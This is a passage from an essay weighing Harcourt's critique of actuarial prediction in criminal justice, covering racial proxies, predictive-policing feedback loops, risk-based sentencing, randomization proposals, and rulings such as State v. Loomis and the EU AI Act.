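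This history supports Gross's account of where the association came from. Whether it supports her claim about prediction is less clear, because the Southern boards she describes were responding to employers' letters, and race governed their decisions without any statistical instrument. Stevenson and Cox, who trace risk assessment to eugenics, caution that "tainted origins" are not automatically a reason to reject its use today.

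Harcourt answers that race makes a general problem visible. In *Henry Louis Gates and Racial Profiling*, Harcourt (2009) borrows the image of the miner's canary from the legal scholars Lani Guinier and Gerald Torres. Just as a dying canary warns miners of bad air, racial profiling warns of the danger in statistical discrimination of every kind. He is right about the arithmetic, since profiling drywall contractors would overrepresent them in the same way. But the harm depends on the group. A contractor can change trades, and few people fear contractors. An imbalance does more damage when the group already carries a stigma, which is close to Schauer's reason for singling out race.

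Gross nevertheless ends by endorsing Harcourt's remedy. She thinks anyone who wants to weaken racial thinking in criminal law should begin with methods that look neutral.

### Criminal records as a stand-in for race

By 2010 many reformers were promoting risk tools to reduce the American prison population. The tools would identify low-risk prisoners to release, and officials could cite the scores to defend their decisions if a released prisoner committed another crime. Harcourt's *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2010) replies that risk scores now depend mostly on prior criminal history, which has become a proxy for race. According to Marquette Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010), he fears that early release based on risk would disproportionately benefit white inmates.

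Suppose a prison holds 500 Black and 500 white prisoners, and 100 of the Black prisoners and 200 of the white ones have records short enough to count as low risk. Releasing all 300 would raise the Black share of the prison from 50 to 57 percent, but it would also free 100 Black prisoners, so a reformer might reasonably accept the higher share. Harcourt's case is stronger if a state can make the same reduction another way. He proposes admitting fewer people to prison, because he thinks new admissions did more than long sentences to fill American prisons. If lower admissions reduced both groups by 150, then 150 Black people would be free instead of 100, and the Black share would stay at 50 percent. Whether the reduction would fall evenly on the two groups depends on which crimes a state stops punishing with prison.

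The argument also applies to how courts assess defendants who were arrested in highway searches. If a minority driver and a majority driver both carry drugs through five rounds of searches at the rates in the one-round illustration, the minority driver has a 67 percent chance of at least one arrest and the majority driver a 32 percent chance. A tool that counts arrests will tend to rate the minority driver as the greater risk, although the two behaved identically. Barnes's correction is hard to apply here, because a judge can see how often police arrested a defendant but not how often they searched him.

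Calling criminal records a "proxy" for race is too strong, because they also distinguish between people of the same race. Abandoning risk assessment tools might not help if judges then consult the same records unaided. Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that rejecting algorithms is at best a superficial response to racial inequality in risk assessment and may be counterproductive.

Harcourt (2015), in a new version of *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, concedes that risk-prediction tools have a political advantage because they protect officials who approve releases. He thinks the harm to racial justice outweighs this advantage. He also extends the ratchet effect to everyone in a higher-risk category, whether or not the category follows racial lines.

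### Feedback in policing software

Harcourt wrote before police departments began buying software that forecasts where crime will occur. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested one such program on records of drug crimes from Oakland, California, in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). The program would have directed police at Black residents about twice as often as at white residents, although drug use was similar in both groups, according to survey-based estimates. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the program sent them. When they added the extra crimes to its data, its forecasts for the same places rose.

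Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a version of the ratchet mathematically. In their model, an officer visits one of two neighborhoods each day, with odds that depend on how much crime police have already found in each. If one neighborhood has even slightly more crime, the visits eventually concentrate there almost completely. Their remedy, which is close to dividing arrests by searches, gives less weight to crimes found in places police visit often. Patrols then settle in proportion to the true crime rates. Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because police learn of them whether or not an officer is nearby, though some communities report less than others.

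A field trial in Los Angeles, reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues, 2018), found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when officers followed an algorithm's forecasts and days when they followed maps made by human crime analysts. Two members of the team had founded the company that sold the software. The trial also concerned burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, so it was an easier test for the software than drug enforcement would have been. And because the analysts also worked from past crime, the trial could show only whether the software did worse than they did. A test of the ratchet would need some patrols assigned without regard to past crime.

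## Whether predicted danger should decide punishment, and Harcourt's alternative

Harcourt's third objection would stand even if a risk tool reduced crime and prisoners were a representative sample of offenders. He argues that the tools have changed people's idea of a just sentence, and that this happened because prediction was easy, not because anyone had shown it to be right.

### How prediction came to shape sentences

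Harcourt writes, in a passage that Sapir quotes, that prediction "has begun to colonize our theories of punishment". Burgess and the researchers who followed him came from sociology and psychology, fields that weren't concerned with the purpose of punishment. They studied which prisoners would break parole because their methods could answer that question. Their tools gave officials a number, which moral theories of punishment rarely do. A judge can look up in a table how likely a burglar is to be arrested again, but may hear anything from probation to several years when asking what the burglar deserves. Theories that could use such a number, above all incapacitation, came to seem natural. And since a criminal record is easy to count and predicts new offenses fairly well, sentences came to depend on it.

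Harcourt borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Carol Steiker, in which a man searches for his car keys under a street lamp, yards from his car, because that is where the light is. Steiker likens predicting dangerousness to the lamp and asks why so many people in criminal justice are gathering under it.

A criminal record can more than double the sentence that the federal guidelines recommend. For an offense at level 20 on their 43-level scale, the recommended range is 33 to 41 months for a person with little or no record and 70 to 87 months for a person with the longest record. But prediction may not be the reason for the increase. Sapir points out that some retributivists think a repeat offender deserves more punishment because he is "thumbing his nose" at the system, and that others think he needs a stronger deterrent. The guidelines cite culpability and deterrence as well as the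 risk of new crimes.

A better test is to look at factors that predict crime without adding to blame. Youth is one, since young people reoffend more and most people blame them less. Desert cannot explain why Virginia's worksheet counts youth and unemployment against a man convicted of rape. In 2023, the US Sentencing Commission cut the points that the federal guidelines add for committing a crime while on probation or parole, though it kept some for people with long records. Many people would find such a crime more blameworthy, but the commission relied heavily on its own research, which had found that the extra points barely improved the prediction of rearrest.

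Barnes considers this the most powerful of Harcourt's objections, but she blames people for the problem rather than the method. She argues that a good actuary first decides what is important, then adjusts the model to the available data and remembers that it is flawed. She is right that officials could use the tools this way. But Harcourt's claim is about what officials tend to do once they have a number, and the record supports this claim. Many of the people who built risk tools warned against using them to set prison terms, and states used them for that anyway.

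Gross doubts that the tools drove the change. She sees a "delightful kind of optimism" in the idea that legislatures would otherwise pursue a moral theory of justice, and suspects that ideology, especially racial ideology, mattered more. She also does not distrust ideas merely because they come from outside the law, since feminism improved the law of rape. The timing supports her doubt about the tools, since no other state followed Illinois for three decades. If easy prediction were enough to change ideas of justice, the change should have come sooner. The tools spread when American politics was turning against rehabilitation, which suggests that many legislators already wanted incapacitation and found the tools useful.

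### Prediction or incapacitation

Sapir thinks Harcourt's target is too narrow. A psychiatrist who calls a prisoner dangerous because of an antisocial disorder, or because the prisoner still claims to be innocent, is also relying on how such prisoners usually behave. Harcourt calls clinical judgment "the hunch rather than the regression" and does not want to return to it. In *A Reader's Companion to Against Prediction*, he defends his focus on statistical tools as a way to meet the strongest case for prediction. The strategy is reasonable, because if an accurate forecast cannot justify a longer sentence, a hunch cannot justify one either.

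The comparison with clinicians also separates two parts of the third objection. Harcourt's account of how numbers attract officials does not apply to a psychiatrist who produces no numbers. His complaint that courts punish people for what they might do applies to both clinical and statistical prediction, and Sapir says it is really about incapacitation. Someone who thinks the state may lock people up to prevent crime will see the history Harcourt describes as a change of mind rather than a distortion. To persuade that person, Harcourt has to show that incapacitation is wrong, not just explain how it became popular.

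Sapir also objects to incapacitation because it makes people suffer for their traits instead of their acts. If danger were reason enough to confine someone, the state could test the whole population instead of waiting for a crime. He also thinks governments turn to incapacitation when they have given up on addressing the causes of crime, such as unemployment and poor schooling. This second objection is weaker, because a government can fund schools and still imprison dangerous people.

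The legal scholar Norval Morris proposed a compromise that avoids much of the first. He argued that desert seldom determines an exact sentence but does rule out terms that are clearly too long or too short. Within those limits, a judge may consider other things, including a well-tested prediction. If a robbery deserves three to five years, a dangerous robber who gets five has not served more than he deserves, though a less dangerous one may serve less for the same crime. Virginia's worksheet is harder to defend on these grounds, because quadrupling the top of a range goes far beyond adjusting a sentence within the limits of desert.

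### Harcourt's exceptions

Harcourt proposes a presumption against prediction, not a ban, and bail is his main example of a possible exception. In the early 1960s, reformers in New York began asking poor defendants about their jobs, families and homes. They recommended release without bail for those whose ties to the city suggested they would return for trial. Judges setting bail had always had to predict whether defendants would return. Where prediction was the whole purpose from the start, Harcourt argues, "there can be no distortion of our conception of punishment". This answers only his third objection, since a bail score could still keep a disproportionate share of one group in jail.

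Sapir replies that the line is hard to draw. Harcourt treats parole as punishment that prediction has distorted, but parole could also be seen as having always been about whether a prisoner was safe to release. Sapir also asks why the original purpose should matter, since a practice can be predictive from the beginning and still be wrong. The later history of bail supports Sapir. In 1984 Congress allowed federal judges to detain defendants before trial because they seemed dangerous, even if they were unlikely to flee. Bail still depended on prediction, but judges could now consider predicted danger as well as the risk of flight.

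Stranger rape is another exception. Harcourt's first objection is certainly weak there, because nearly all offenders are men, and police who focus on men are unlikely to encourage women to commit the crime.

Harcourt also writes that the social divisions prediction reinforces are "perhaps acceptable" when the targets are child molesters, terrorists and serial killers. Sapir answers that if a sentence based on predicted danger is unjust, a worse crime does not make it just. The exception could also expand to other crimes, since politicians have declared "war" on drug trafficking, drunk driving and domestic violence. Prejudice against a profiled group does the most harm where the crime is most feared. Harcourt defends the exception by weighing costs against benefits, which, as Sapir says, does not answer the objection about just punishment. Harcourt could say that justice is a strong constraint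 that can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. He would then have to say how many lives are enough, and why the exception excludes a prolific armed robber.

### What Harcourt means by randomization

"Against Prediction" proposes two changes, which Barnes quotes. The first is "random sampling in police practice". Tax officials would choose returns to audit at random, and airport screeners would choose passengers to search the same way. The second is "eliminating the use of predictions of future dangerousness" after conviction. Judges would sentence for the crime, without adding years for what the offender might do next, and parole boards would not use forecasts to decide release. "Randomization" is a slightly misleading name for this second change, because the book does not propose choosing sentences by lottery.

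Harcourt (2006), in *Embracing Chance*, argues that every modern theory of punishment reaches questions that evidence or principles cannot settle, and that its defenders then take a "leap of faith". One of his examples is a study by the economist Steven Levitt of what happens when teenagers become subject to adult courts. Violent crime by eighteen-year-olds fell by 3.8 percent in states where punishment became much harsher at that age, and rose by 23.1 percent in states where punishment became more lenient. Levitt attributed the difference to deterrence because he thought locking more people up would have taken longer to reduce crime. Harcourt replies that nobody knows how fast either effect works, so annual figures cannot distinguish them. Principles can also leave questions unsettled. John Stuart Mill, who thought the state should interfere only to prevent harm to others, could not decide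 whether the law should punish pimps.

Harcourt would rely only on claims that follow from physical facts, such as that a prisoner cannot commit burglaries outside the prison, and leave the remaining choices to chance. For a murder with a legal range of 15 to 25 years, the judge would draw the number of years from an urn. Incapacitation is the only purpose of punishment that meets this standard, which is awkward for him, although the physical fact does not settle whom to confine or for how long.

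Harcourt's view of uncertainty is too sweeping. Two theories can both be unproven while one has much better evidence, and choosing between them by coin toss ignores that difference. Harcourt relies on such differences himself. In the same essay, he says he and the economist Jens Ludwig have a better explanation than "broken windows" policing for New York's fall in crime, though he admits neither is proven.

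In 1982 the Brooklyn judge Alan Friess let a pickpocket toss a coin to decide whether he would serve 20 or 30 days in jail. He won the toss and got 20. Friess resigned, and a state commission barred him from ever serving as a judge in New York again. Harcourt thinks sentencing by coin toss offends people because they believe judges have a rational way to choose. He accepts the philosopher R. A. Duff's view that a lottery is fair only when there is no other acceptable way to distribute a burden, and he thinks sentencing meets that condition. But Friess could have given every such pickpocket 25 days, which requires no more knowledge than a coin toss and treats people who commit the same crime alike.

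Economists have also asked whether a lottery would weaken deterrence. Alon Harel and Uzi Segal compare a fixed term of five years with an even chance of two years or eight. They assume that people value the next few years of freedom most, and put the loss at 90 units for five years, 39 for two and 132 for eight. The average loss under the lottery is 85.5 units, so an offender would prefer it to the fixed term. Harcourt replies, correctly, that whoever designs the lottery can make it harsher until its average loss matches that of the fixed term. He is less convincing when he says that a lottery would leave sentences as certain as a system based on criminal records. A murderer whose record puts him at 18 years knows his term in advance, while one facing a draw between 10 and 20 years could get any term in that range, with an average of 15. The uncertainty may even help Harcourt's case, since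 later experiments by Harel and others found that uncertain penalties deterred people more.

In *Randomization in Criminal Justice*, Harcourt, Harel and colleagues (2009) debate the use of chance in criminal justice. Harcourt's contribution is more cautious, saying that courts should "well, perhaps" begin to rely more on chance. He rules out choosing whom to accuse by lot, and he would never use the same lottery to set punishments for murder and pickpocketing. He suggests that legislators who cannot choose between 6 and 12 months for an assault could draw lots once and apply the result to everyone. This would answer the complaint about unequal treatment, but it leaves little reason to prefer drawing lots to choosing the midpoint.

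### Objections to random policing

Barnes argues that randomization cannot remove human judgment, because someone must still decide which highways to patrol, how often, and which crimes matter most. She compares randomization with the federal sentencing guidelines, which limited judges' discretion and gave prosecutors more power through their choice of charges. Harcourt partly concedes the point, because planning random patrols requires choosing a unit, such as a precinct, a neighborhood or a number of residents, and each choice sends police to different people. This problem is small for tax audits, where the agency already has a list of returns to draw from, but much greater for street policing, which has no such list.

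Moskos has trouble picturing randomization outside airports and traffic patrol, and sees little use for it where everyone belongs to the same minority. Choosing residents at random there would not change the group's share of arrests. How many officers a city sends to each neighborhood matters more, and *Embracing Chance* proposes to divide them by population. A neighborhood with ten times the murder rate of another would then get no more officers per resident. This would harm its residents, and the finding that additional officers prevent more homicides per head among Black Americans suggests that the harm could be great.

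Barnes also raises two constitutional problems. The Fourth Amendment generally requires some suspicion or the person's consent before a search, and the Supreme Court has interpreted the Eighth Amendment to forbid arbitrary punishment. The Eighth Amendment problem affects sentencing lotteries but not the book's proposal. The Fourth Amendment problem is serious for highway searches. The Court has allowed police to stop every driver at sobriety checkpoints, but in 2000 it rejected checkpoints in Indianapolis whose main purpose was to find drugs. In *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, Harcourt and Meares reply that "individualized" suspicion usually rests on group traits anyway, and that an evenhanded random search can be more reasonable. That is an argument for changing the law. Under current law, Harcourt's proposal is easier to apply to audits and airport screening than to the drug searches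 that take up much of his book.

### What courts and legislatures have done

The best-known constitutional argument against risk-based sentencing is narrower than Harcourt's. In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, Sonja Starr (2014) argues that the equal protection clause forbids courts to base sentences on sex or poverty, even when these predict crime. The Supreme Court requires a strong justification for treating men and women differently, and in 1983 it refused to let a state treat a probationer's poverty as proof that he was dangerous. Starr adds that the tools estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, whereas a judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how much a longer sentence would change that likelihood. Her constitutional argument does not apply to criminal history, so a state could satisfy it by removing sex, schooling and employment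 from its worksheet. Harcourt would still object to basing sentences on the remaining predictors, including criminal history.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge had mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, before sentencing him. Loomis objected that the company kept its method secret, that the scores described groups, and that the tool took his sex into account. The court said that judges may consider a score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. Yet it also allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, so a score can still help decide which of two people who committed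 the same crime is imprisoned.

The European Union has gone further toward Harcourt's position. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. The Act gives the presumption of innocence as a reason, which is close to Harcourt's concern about punishing people for what they may do. But the ban doesn't cover systems that use other evidence. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime, and reoffending tools that draw on other evidence are regulated as "high-risk". A paper worksheet like Virginia's would probably not count as AI.

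The United States has not broadly rejected prediction, and courts in many states still consult risk tools in sentencing. The federal prison system scores prisoners with a tool called PATTERN, created under the First Step Act of 2018, which uses separate scales for men and women and counts age and criminal history. Eligible prisoners earn credits toward earlier release by completing programs, but generally only those with a minimum or low risk score can use the credits. Two prisoners can therefore complete the same programs and leave at different times because one is younger or has a longer record.
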